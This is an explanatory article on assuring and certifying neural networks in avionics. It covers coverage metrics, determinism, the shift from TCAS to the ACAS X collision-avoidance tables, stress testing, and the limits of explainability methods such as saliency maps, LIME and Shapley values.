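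The reverser neuron can make only two errors, opening the reverser when it should stay shut and keeping it shut when it should open, and a safety team can assess the effects of both without looking inside the neuron. But the team cannot list the circumstances that would cause these errors, so it cannot say how likely they are or whether two supposedly independent systems would fail together. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the AI component, followed by further tests in the complete system and the aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, concludes that assurance and certification methods still need significant advances before such components can enter safety-critical systems.

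### Counting neurons instead of lines

Because code coverage is so uninformative for a neural network, researchers tried to measure how much of the network itself a set of tests exercises. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In all 15 networks it examined, ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code but activated no more than about a third of the neurons. In three large image classifiers, they activated less than 2%. Full neuron coverage is therefore harder to reach than full code coverage, at least in a large network, though a single test with all inputs true achieves it in the reverser neuron.

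A harder coverage target is useful only if reaching it finds more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered images to fool eight networks, including two that predict steering angles for cars, and to increase neuron coverage. They made 2,095 sets of tests. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and success in fooling the network, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to come with less realistic images.

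Earlier work had reported better results. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that those tests found faults mostly because their designers had searched for inputs that fool networks, rather than because coverage was high. Copying MC/DC more closely did not help either. In a small experiment on one network, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found that an MC/DC-inspired measure tended to fall as the share of fooling images in a test set rose (a correlation of −0.54).

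However, fooling images may be an unfair way to judge coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a test set of only odd cases could expose many faults yet have low coverage, because it leaves most ordinary situations untested.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) largely avoids this problem by using images from standard test sets that the networks had misclassified, grouped by probable cause. To check the grouping, the researchers retrained two networks on most of one group at a time. One network got an average of 67% of the remaining images in that group right, but only 28% of those in other groups, so the groups seem to reflect separate faults. Across four small networks and five sizes of test set, neuron coverage had a significant correlation with the number of faults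 in only 2 of 20 cases. A measure of how varied the images were, which did not use the tested network's neurons, correlated with faults in nearly every case, though only modestly, at 0.25 to 0.39.

Other internal measures have had some success. Surprise coverage compares the neuron outputs for a test with those for the training data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that surprise coverage correlates positively with error detection, unlike measures based on neuron outputs alone. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests failed more often when they covered more of the network's "critical pathways".

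A newer criterion, Neural Coverage, measures how widely neuron outputs spread. Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can make it fall. Two tests that give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more, with outputs of 5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the set still includes the original tests. The criterion also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

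A measure that predicted faults well would be useful, but it would not do what structural coverage does under DO-178C. Researchers also doubt that code coverage predicts defects in ordinary software, as Harel-Canada and colleagues note, but avionics engineers also use it to find code that no requirement explains, such as the mechanics' override. An inactive neuron doesn't help engineers find anything similar, because nobody put it there for a reason.

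### Is a neural network deterministic?

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues that aviation's requirements break down for AI systems because these systems are non-deterministic. In its roadmap, however, the FAA describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms", although it also calls for tools compatible with "the stochastic nature of AI".

Zietsman gives two main reasons. The first is that a program may choose its output by random sampling. This applies to many language models, the paper's main concern, but not to a runway detector that always reports its highest score. The second is that the link between a network's requirements and its implementation is statistical. This is a traceability problem and does not affect whether the outputs repeat. Neither reverser neuron has a weight that traces to a requirement, yet both always give the same answer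 to the same input.

The FAA is right about frozen networks as long as the code that runs them is deterministic, a condition that *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* states explicitly. Under that condition, the dispute is about arithmetic.

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each addition. The order of addition can therefore change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting 100,000,000 first and then adding 1 gives 1. Differences in a network are normally far smaller, but one could still move a value across a threshold if the value was almost exactly on it.

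Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated runs on a single device typically give identical results, but another type of GPU may group the additions differently, which can change the result. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that the other inputs a GPU processes in the same batch can also change an output, even when the seed and the GPU routines stay the same.

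Avionics engineers can avoid these effects because they choose the processor, the code and the batch size. They can fix the order of addition, or use whole numbers, whose sums do not depend on order as long as they stay within range. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) uses whole numbers on small ARM processors, so the result no longer depends on which routine the software selects. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates predictable C code to run a network on ordinary processor cores without a GPU. It is a project of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse.

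Engineers also analyse the longest time the code can take, since an avionics computer must deliver its answer on schedule. Producing identical outputs does not guarantee that they arrive on time. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* reports measured times from 16 to 54 milliseconds over ten runs of the same network on an NVIDIA GPU. The code had no branches, so the variation came from the hardware.

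Training is much harder to repeat than inference. It usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and small differences can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites research in which changing a single bit in the starting weights led to a very different model. Engineers can record the seeds that generate this randomness, but hardware and software also affect the result. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reports earlier findings that these alone could change a network's overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and its accuracy on a single class of images by up to 52.4%. A retrained runway detector could therefore score almost the same as the old one overall but be far worse at recognising one kind of runway.

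## What changed when collision avoidance became probabilistic?

In collision avoidance, engineers have already replaced written safety logic with computed numbers. The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), follows human-written rules. Its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up values in a *policy table* that a computer calculated from a probabilistic model. Both track nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, issue a *resolution advisory*, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The airliner version of ACAS X takes the same inputs and issues the same kinds of advisory as TCAS, so the two systems differ mainly in how they choose an advisory.

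### The written rules of TCAS II

The US Congress required TCAS after airliners collided with small aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, set out its logic, which in outline has four steps:

1. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and computes the time to closest approach and the distance by which the aircraft will miss each other.
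2. If both are below their thresholds, an advisory is needed. The time threshold rises with altitude, from 15 seconds just above 1,000 feet to 35 seconds above 20,000 feet.
3. TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation.
4. In that direction, it picks the weakest advisory that gives enough separation.

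*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 review by ACAS X developers Katz, Moss and colleagues, gives an example in which the aircraft need 400 feet of separation and descending is the better direction. Levelling off would not give 400 feet, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS advises that rate rather than 2,500 feet per minute. An engineer can explain the advice to descend by naming the thresholds and separations that TCAS compared.

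The full TCAS logic is much more complicated because it contains many more rules for sensor errors, late responses and multiple aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. People could read every rule and still not know how the rules would work together. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

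The rules also depended too much on pilots following advisories. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen, Germany, and TCAS issued one crew an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. The first crew descended because a controller had told them to, and the collision killed 71 people. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented it by reversing the other crew's advisory, but the logic did not allow the reversal. Needless alerts were a more routine problem, and in US monitoring data, more than 80% of advisories came during normal operations.

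### A table of costs

The designers of ACAS X, many of them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, modeled an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the penalties for states and actions. For vertical advisories, a state combines the two aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they are close horizontally, and the previous advisory. The model treats the other aircraft's accelerations as random and assigns probabilities to a range of pilot delays. A *near mid-air collision*, in which aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a very large penalty. Issuing an advisory has a small penalty, and strengthening or reversing it adds to that penalty.

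A method called *dynamic programming* then works backwards from the moment of possible collision. For each state s and action a, it computes

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the cost of the best action available there.

Suppose that a near-collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 2. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) At the last step, the intruder is slightly above. The model puts the probability of a near-collision at 3% with no advisory, 0.8% with a descent and 8.8% with a climb:

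- No advisory: 0.03 × 1,000 = 30
- Descend: 2 + 0.008 × 1,000 = 10
- Climb: 2 + 0.088 × 1,000 = 90

The program stores all three costs and uses the lowest, 10, as the cost of being in that state. It then moves back one step. An action that leads to this state half the time, and to safety otherwise, has an expected cost of 5 plus its own immediate cost. The program repeats this until the table is full. For the 2012 version, with up to 10 million states, this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

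In flight, the sensors never establish the exact state. Once a second, ACAS X therefore produces a set of possible states and gives each a weight b(s), which represents its probability. It then chooses the action a that minimises

Σ b(s)Q(s,a)

Some papers store the values as rewards and choose the largest, which comes to the same thing. If the intruder is probably slightly above but may be slightly below, the calculation could be:

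| Possible state | Weight | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly above | 0.6 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Intruder slightly below | 0.4 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| **Weighted cost** | | **30** | **58** | **42** |

The system waits, although an advisory would be the best choice if either state were certain. A second later, a better measurement might raise the first weight to 0.9. The expected penalty for descending is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18, compared with 82 for climbing and still 30 for waiting, so the pilots hear "Descend".

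### What became harder to explain

An engineer can explain a TCAS advisory by pointing to the rules that produced it. For an ACAS X advisory, the engineer can compare the expected costs of the possible actions, for example 18 for descending and 30 for waiting. This is still an explanation, because each number has a defined meaning, unlike the weights in a neural network, and anyone with the model and the costs can repeat the calculation.

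But no written rule corresponds to the advisory. In the example, the system switches from waiting to descending when the first weight passes 0.75. That threshold follows from the costs and probabilities together rather than from anyone's direct choice, and changing any of them would move it. If the designers raised the cost of an advisory from 2 to 25, descending would cost 33 even with the intruder known to be above, and the system would issue no advisory. The same change would alter entries throughout the table. A reviewer could read every cost and still not know from them what the system will do in a particular encounter.

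Traceability changes similarly. A manufacturer can trace its lookup code to a requirement to use the table, and can check that it has loaded the correct table. But it can trace the table's entries only to the model, the costs and the program used to compute them.

An early plot of the optimised logic surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. It showed when the system would alert if both aircraft were flying level, and the alerting region had a notch where they were at nearly the same altitude, meaning the system would delay the alert there. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that waiting a little shows which aircraft will end up higher, and so avoids needless alerts and advisories that would soon have to be reversed. Somebody would have had to think of such a delay and write it into TCAS, but in ACAS X the optimisation produced it and the engineers worked out the reason afterwards.

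ACAS X still has some written rules, which add *online costs* to the table's values during flight, for example to discourage descents near the ground. When two equipped aircraft meet, one may send the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", and a large online cost then rules out climbing. If either cost decides the outcome, the explanation is about as direct as it would be for TCAS.

The FAA roadmap describes ACAS X as using "weighted risk models developed through machine learning", and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's exhibition page *ACAS X* also uses the term "machine learning". The term fits only loosely, because people specified the model and the costs, and dynamic programming computed the best policy for them. The table was not produced by training on labelled examples, as a runway detector would be. Learning from data had a larger part in the testing, where developers generated realistic encounters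 from statistical models fitted to nine months of US radar tracks. They also used automated search to help adjust the costs. Regulators have not accepted a neural network for this job, though readers who equate machine learning with neural networks would think they had.

### Ten reversals in 21 seconds

After stating the objectives as costs, the designers still had to revise those costs repeatedly. Holland and colleagues describe fifteen months in which the team produced nine versions of the logic, simulated each one, and changed the costs when the results looked wrong.

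The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Pilots had raised concerns about reversals during TCAS's development, because an order to descend may confuse a crew that has just started to climb. The team increased the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The final version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

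Assigning an infinite penalty to an action effectively creates a rule against it. A reviewer can read, trace and test a rule such as "never reverse twice", which the team added because optimising over finite penalties had produced behaviour no pilot would accept.

Pilots are also reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, even when crossing its altitude is the safest choice. The first version of ACAS X advised such crossings 54% more often than TCAS, and the last version 53% less often. Controllers worried mainly about advisories that take an aircraft away from its cleared altitude. They must stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they know that it is following an advisory. The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more of these disruptive climbs and descents. In response, the team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's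 current and advised vertical speeds. By the ninth version, disruptive advisories were 28% below the TCAS level. Advisories to climb or descend faster became 6% more common, because ACAS X tends to start with a mild advisory and strengthen it if necessary.

In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued over a third more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. The designers had not modelled these approaches, so the system treated two airplanes flying side by side on purpose as a collision risk. To fix this, they created a variant called ACAS Xo, which applies a separate table to an aircraft that the pilot selects.

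### How much safer is it?

The main comparisons with TCAS come from simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports results that the FAA presented for a later version.

| Comparison with TCAS | Near-collision risk | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | 46% lower | 40% lower |
| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | 59% lower | 50% or 59% lower |
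| FAA results in Lee and colleagues, 2018 | 17% to 54% lower | 52% lower |

The 2012 article gives the reduction in risk from TCAS to ACAS X as 47% in one place and 54% in another. Its risk ratios, measured against flying with no collision avoidance system, are 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, which imply a reduction of about 46%. The 54% seems to be the share of the risk that remained. The 2013 paper gives two figures for alerts without reconciling them.

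The fall in alerts is fairly consistent, but the safety advantage varies. In encounters generated from the US radar data, the near-collision risk was 59% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS in 2013, but only about 20% lower in the 2018 results. ACAS X had changed in between, and the test settings may have changed too, so the reason for the drop is unclear from the figures alone. The 54% in the 2018 row comes from the smallest set, which had 100,000 encounters. The sets with 6 million and 75 million encounters gave 20% and 17%. On this evidence, ACAS X still looks safer than TCAS, but by less than the early papers suggested.

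Flight tests could not settle the question. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns, far too few to measure such a rare event, and they planned each one to keep the aircraft safely apart. Katz and colleagues report that the team used the data to check its simulations and learn what pilots thought of the alerts. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States then led to changes in the traffic alerts, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft before any advisory, and in the software that tracks those aircraft.

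### Finding failures and putting them into words

Since nobody can read the table and spot its mistakes, developers have to look for encounters in which it fails. Random simulation is slow because failures are rare. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning algorithm controls the random events in a simulation, such as when a pilot turns or begins to climb. Each simulated encounter scores higher if it ends in a near-collision or involves more probable manoeuvres, and lower as the miss distance grows. The algorithm uses these scores to decide what to try next. The method needs only the advisories, not access to the logic under test.

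Lee and colleagues ran the search on a prototype of ACAS X in 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. The encounters started from situations likely to go wrong and the algorithm searched for the worst outcome, so the 18 are not a failure rate. In one near-collision, an aircraft received an advisory to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the climb began from below the other aircraft and brought them closer together.

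With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to fly at the same vertical speed. The ACAS X team already knew of this weakness, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs and also affects TCAS.

The researchers then searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting points, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Some of the 28 happened because ACAS X alerts later. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS resolved the conflict by alerting sooner. Alerting later also spares pilots many needless alerts, so the designers had to weigh that benefit against the risk of alerting too late.

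A long list of failures is still hard to learn from. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) used *grammar-based decision trees* to sort them in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*. An ordinary decision tree divides cases with questions such as "Is the speed below 200?" A grammar-based tree can also ask about events over time, and the phrases attached to the grammar's symbols are used to translate the result into English. A typical output is "at some point, advisory is active and vertical rate is less than 2".

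The analysis covered 10,000 simulated encounters, 863 of them near-collisions, with 77 variables recorded every second. One tree divided the near-collisions into six groups. In one group, an aircraft accelerated towards the other at the last moment. In another, the aircraft crossed safely without an advisory and then turned back towards each other. In a third, they crossed during the pilot's response delay. The trees classified about 96% of encounters correctly, although labelling every encounter "no near-collision" would have been 91% accurate.

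These descriptions helped the ACAS X team, but they explain the encounters rather than the table. A tree can show that the aircraft crossed while a pilot was still reacting, but an engineer has to go back to the weights and costs to find out why the system advised a climb at that moment.

### Replacing the table with 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns. Describing a horizontal encounter takes seven variables, so dynamic programming produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a table that the developers had already reduced to 120 million states. With a score for each of five advisories in every state, that table holds 600 million numbers and exceeds 2 gigabytes. Older certified avionics could handle about 120 megabytes.

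Their proposal was to train neural networks to reproduce the table. The best-known design has 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are close vertically. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and outputs a score for each of the five advisories: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The number of parameters in each is

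(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305

At four bytes per parameter, one network takes about 53 kilobytes and all 45 take 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table.

The scores of the best and second-best advisories are often close, so a small error can change the advice. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the networks with a heavier penalty for errors that favoured the wrong advisory. In states that called for a turn, a network trained this way gave the same turn as the table 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% without the penalty. In simulated encounters, the networks did better than the table on most measures, which the researchers attribute to smoother behaviour between the table's grid points.

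*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement when it compared five of the 45 networks with the full tables. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of states where it called for no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it called for a turn. These tables had about 450 million states, nearly four times as many as the one in the 2018 paper, so part of the gap between the two papers' results may come from comparing different versions. Overall accuracy is still a poor guide, because most states need no manoeuvre and those are easy to get right.

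The networks also lose much of the explanation that the table still offered, because only their outputs, not their weights, represent costs. But engineers can check the networks against the table state by state, and researchers have made them a standard test case for mathematical proofs about neural networks.

A *safety net* can correct a network's errors by keeping the original table entries wherever the network gets the advisory wrong. Boniol and colleagues cite an estimate that this takes at least 65 megabytes, even with one of the table's variables fixed. They instead propose *decision diagrams*, which merge repeated patterns in the table. This shrinks each of their five tables from 944 megabytes to less than 3 while giving the same advisory in every state.

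However, the diagrams store only the best advisory and discard the costs. In the earlier example, they would record "descend" for one state and "climb" for the other. They would not show that waiting was the best choice when the system could not tell which state it was in. ACAS X also combines the costs from several intruders, which the diagrams cannot do.

### What the standards use

RTCA accepted ACAS X as a standard in September 2018. The current edition for airliners, DO-385A, specifies the logic in the programming language Julia, and manufacturers' equipment looks up advisories in a supplied table. The FAA has a matching approval route for equipment makers. The design does not use neural networks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) still treats them as a research use case for working out how to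 certify AI.

Deployment of ACAS X has been slower than its approval. In 2018, Lee and colleagues expected it to be in wide use in the near future. In 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the system that regulators require, and expected it to remain in service well after ACAS X arrives. Aircraft using the two systems will therefore have to share airspace, and ACAS X uses the same coordination messages as TCAS to make this possible. Storage is still an obstacle for small uncrewed aircraft. In 2026, Boniol and colleagues could not fit the original ACAS Xu tables on any of the four small processor boards they tested.

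## Can explanation methods recover a network's reasons?

The costs in the ACAS X table have a defined meaning, so an engineer can compare them to explain why the system advised a descent. The weights of a neural network seldom have a defined meaning, so researchers have developed methods for investigating why a trained network produces its results.

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) wrote *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* as part of a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of machine-learning avionics. The report distinguishes between explaining a whole system and explaining one of its outputs. A certifier who has to approve a runway detector wants to know how it works in general, while an investigator may want to know why it missed a particular runway.

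In principle, a deterministic network's architecture and weights already explain both. Explanation methods offer a simpler account that people can follow, but that account may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not match what the network computes.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an input had the most influence on an output. To make one, an engineer needs the network, an image and a score to explain, such as the probability of "helicopter". The simplest method is to cover a small rectangle of the image with a plain colour, run the network again, and record how far the score falls. Repeating this across the image gives a heat map. The *gradient* method instead calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly.

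Explanation methods can expose unwanted associations that a network has learned. Cima and colleagues give the example of Daedalean's aircraft detector, which once misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a part with much the same triangular shape as a cone.

A saliency map shows which pixels influenced a network's output, but not how the network used them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, illustrated this with a photograph of a husky. The maps for the labels "husky" and "flute" look almost the same.

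The gradient method also measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs, whereas people usually want to know why the network produced that output. One of the reverser neurons computes max(0, 2A + B + C − 2). In cruise all three inputs are 0, so the sum is −2 and a tiny change in any input leaves the output at zero. Every gradient is therefore zero and the map is blank, even though the reverser is shut because the aircraft is not on the ground.

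*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies the gradient method to a network that steers one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. The network was trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the network to collect more reward. The airspace is a square 40 nautical miles across, with a circular zone 10 miles wide in the middle. The network has six inputs and about 17,800 parameters, and at each step it scores three options: turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right, or carry on.

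In a sample flight, the zone's coordinates had the largest gradients as the aircraft passed it, and the distance to the target had the largest afterwards. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal, but the design gives little support for that interpretation. The gradient measures how the network responds to a change in the zone's coordinates, but the zone never moves, so training gave the network no information about how to respond to such a change. The researchers also took the gradient of the highest score rather than of the difference between scores. If moving the zone would lower all three scores equally, the gradient would be large but the aircraft would still turn the same way. The gradient therefore may not explain why the network chose left over right, which a controller would probably want to know.

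### Sanity checks and what followed

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. In one of their *sanity checks*, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which should change the maps greatly because it erases what the network learned. In another, they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels. Cima and colleagues report that the gradient method passed, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights broader regions. Guided backpropagation, a variant that ignores negative gradients to make the picture cleaner, failed. A map that traces an aircraft's outline can look convincing even if an untrained network would produce the same outline.

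*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still not help with the task. A bad result may also be partly due to the test itself. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that maps from trained and randomised networks can stay deceptively similar because some of the image's structure survives the randomisation.

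Another approach is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how fast the score falls. But an image full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues retrained the network on the altered images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that they found several methods ranked pixels little better than chance. The same paper warns that deletion tests are sensitive to the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted or the correct class. It also cites work in which imperceptible changes to the image altered the maps. An engineer who submits a saliency map as evidence would have to defend both the method that produced it and the test used to evaluate that method.

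### LIME and Shapley values

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) approximates a network near one input with a model that people can read. For an image, the program divides the picture into patches of neighbouring pixels, greys out different combinations of them, and records the network's score each time. It then fits a linear formula that uses only a few patches, giving more weight to versions close to the original. In general, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

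L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the network f, π defines which inputs count as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME's developers used it on a classifier that had called a husky a wolf, and the important patches turned out to be snow.

The result depends on what counts as near, and a linear formula may be unable to express the rule. Suppose LIME weights all eight on-off combinations of the reverser inputs equally. The best linear fit to the decision is then −0.25 + 0.75A + 0.25B + 0.25C. This fit correctly ranks weight on the wheels (A) as most important. But when A is false and the other two are true, it gives 0.25 instead of 0, so the explanation doesn't show that weight on the wheels is required.

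*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain an output, the program treats each input as a player. It starts from baseline values, switches the inputs to their actual values in every possible order, and averages the change that each one causes. For n inputs, input i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

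where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The values add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline. With many inputs there are too many sets to try, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the sum.

Take just weight on wheels (A) and wheel speed (B), with a baseline of both false. Both are now true, and the output is 1 for "deploy". If the rule is A AND B, neither input changes anything alone:

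- φ_A = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5
- φ_B = 0.5, by the same calculation

If the rule is A OR B, either input is enough alone:

- φ_A = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5
- φ_B = 0.5 again

The explanations are identical. Under the OR rule, however, a faulty wheel-speed sensor could open the reverser in flight.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects any method whose values add up in this way and which scores each input separately when inputs do not interact. These methods include SHAP and another popular one, Integrated Gradients. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, and without further assumptions, one cannot rely on such values to predict better than guessing how the output would respond if an input changed. Even a value of zero does not mean that the network ignores the input. Bilodeau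 and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the network many times to test it. For the reverser, that means switching A to false and seeing whether the door shuts.

For small networks, proof can replace sampling. *VeriX* (2022) searches for a set of pixels such that, if they are held fixed, no small change to the others can move the output beyond a chosen tolerance. For a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, these pixels lay mainly along the centreline, as an engineer would hope.

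### Asking about concepts

Engineers often prefer to ask how a concept, such as a wet runway, affects a network's output rather than how individual pixels do. *Testing with concept activation vectors* starts with a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images. The engineer runs both sets through the network, records the values inside one layer, and fits a boundary between the two sets of values. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept. The program then calculates the share of runway images whose "runway" score would rise if the layer's values moved slightly in that direction.

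*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes three ways these directions can mislead. A direction may change meaning from one layer to the next, vary with the concept's position in the image, or mix several concepts. For instance, if most photographs of wet runways are also dark, the wet-runway direction may partly represent darkness. A more basic limit, described in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is that many concept methods need people to choose and label the concepts beforehand, and people would probably not have chosen traffic cones when testing the helicopter detector.

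*Feature-guided analysis* records which neurons have high or low outputs when a feature is present, then fits a decision tree to them to produce rules such as "if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34, the feature is present". A rule's *precision* is how often it is right when it applies, and its *recall* is the share of images with the feature that it covers. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the original results for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that tracks the centreline using camera images.

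| Feature in the image | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Centreline present | 93% | 100% |
| Centreline absent | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow present | 100% | 69% |
| Aircraft on the centreline | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| No skid marks | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 rules | 77% | 62% |

All the rules had perfect precision on the training images, because the method discards any that do not. On new images, the rule for "aircraft on the centreline" was wrong more than 85% of the time, and the rule for a missing centreline failed to detect 88% of the cases. The data set had only 450 images, which may partly explain these errors.

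Formica and colleagues could not repeat the experiment because the network is proprietary. On handwritten digits, they found rules with 99.6% precision but only 60% recall. A follow-up, *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026), raised recall on digits by about 26% by combining several rules, with almost no loss of precision. Nobody has shown that combining rules would work as well for TaxiNet, where precision was much lower to start with.

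### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Researchers can use *distillation* to try to explain the whole policy of a network that chooses actions. They run the network in a simulator, record the action it chooses in each situation, and fit a decision tree to these records. A person can then follow the tree's questions to an action.

A tree that copies the network imperfectly will eventually steer into a situation that the network would have avoided and that the tree's training examples don't cover. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore collects data in rounds. The tree does some of the steering, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each new situation, and the program refits the tree. *ReShap* (2026) uses only situations that the network itself reaches, arguing that this keeps the copy faithful to what the network does. That is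 reasonable for describing normal operation, but people are most likely to want an explanation when something unusual has happened.

Trees can also grow too large to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from distilled trees and merges what remains. Both this paper and *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) use size as a proxy for readability.

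A tree can match every record without being faithful to the network. A tree fitted to the reverser neuron's eight on-off cases would match all of them, but it would normally split the landing-gear input at 0.5. This implies that the reverser stays shut whenever the gear carries less than half the expected weight. If B and C are both true, however, the neuron opens the reverser at any load above 0.25. If the reverser had opened at a load of 0.4, an investigator who trusted the tree would wrongly conclude that it had stayed shut.

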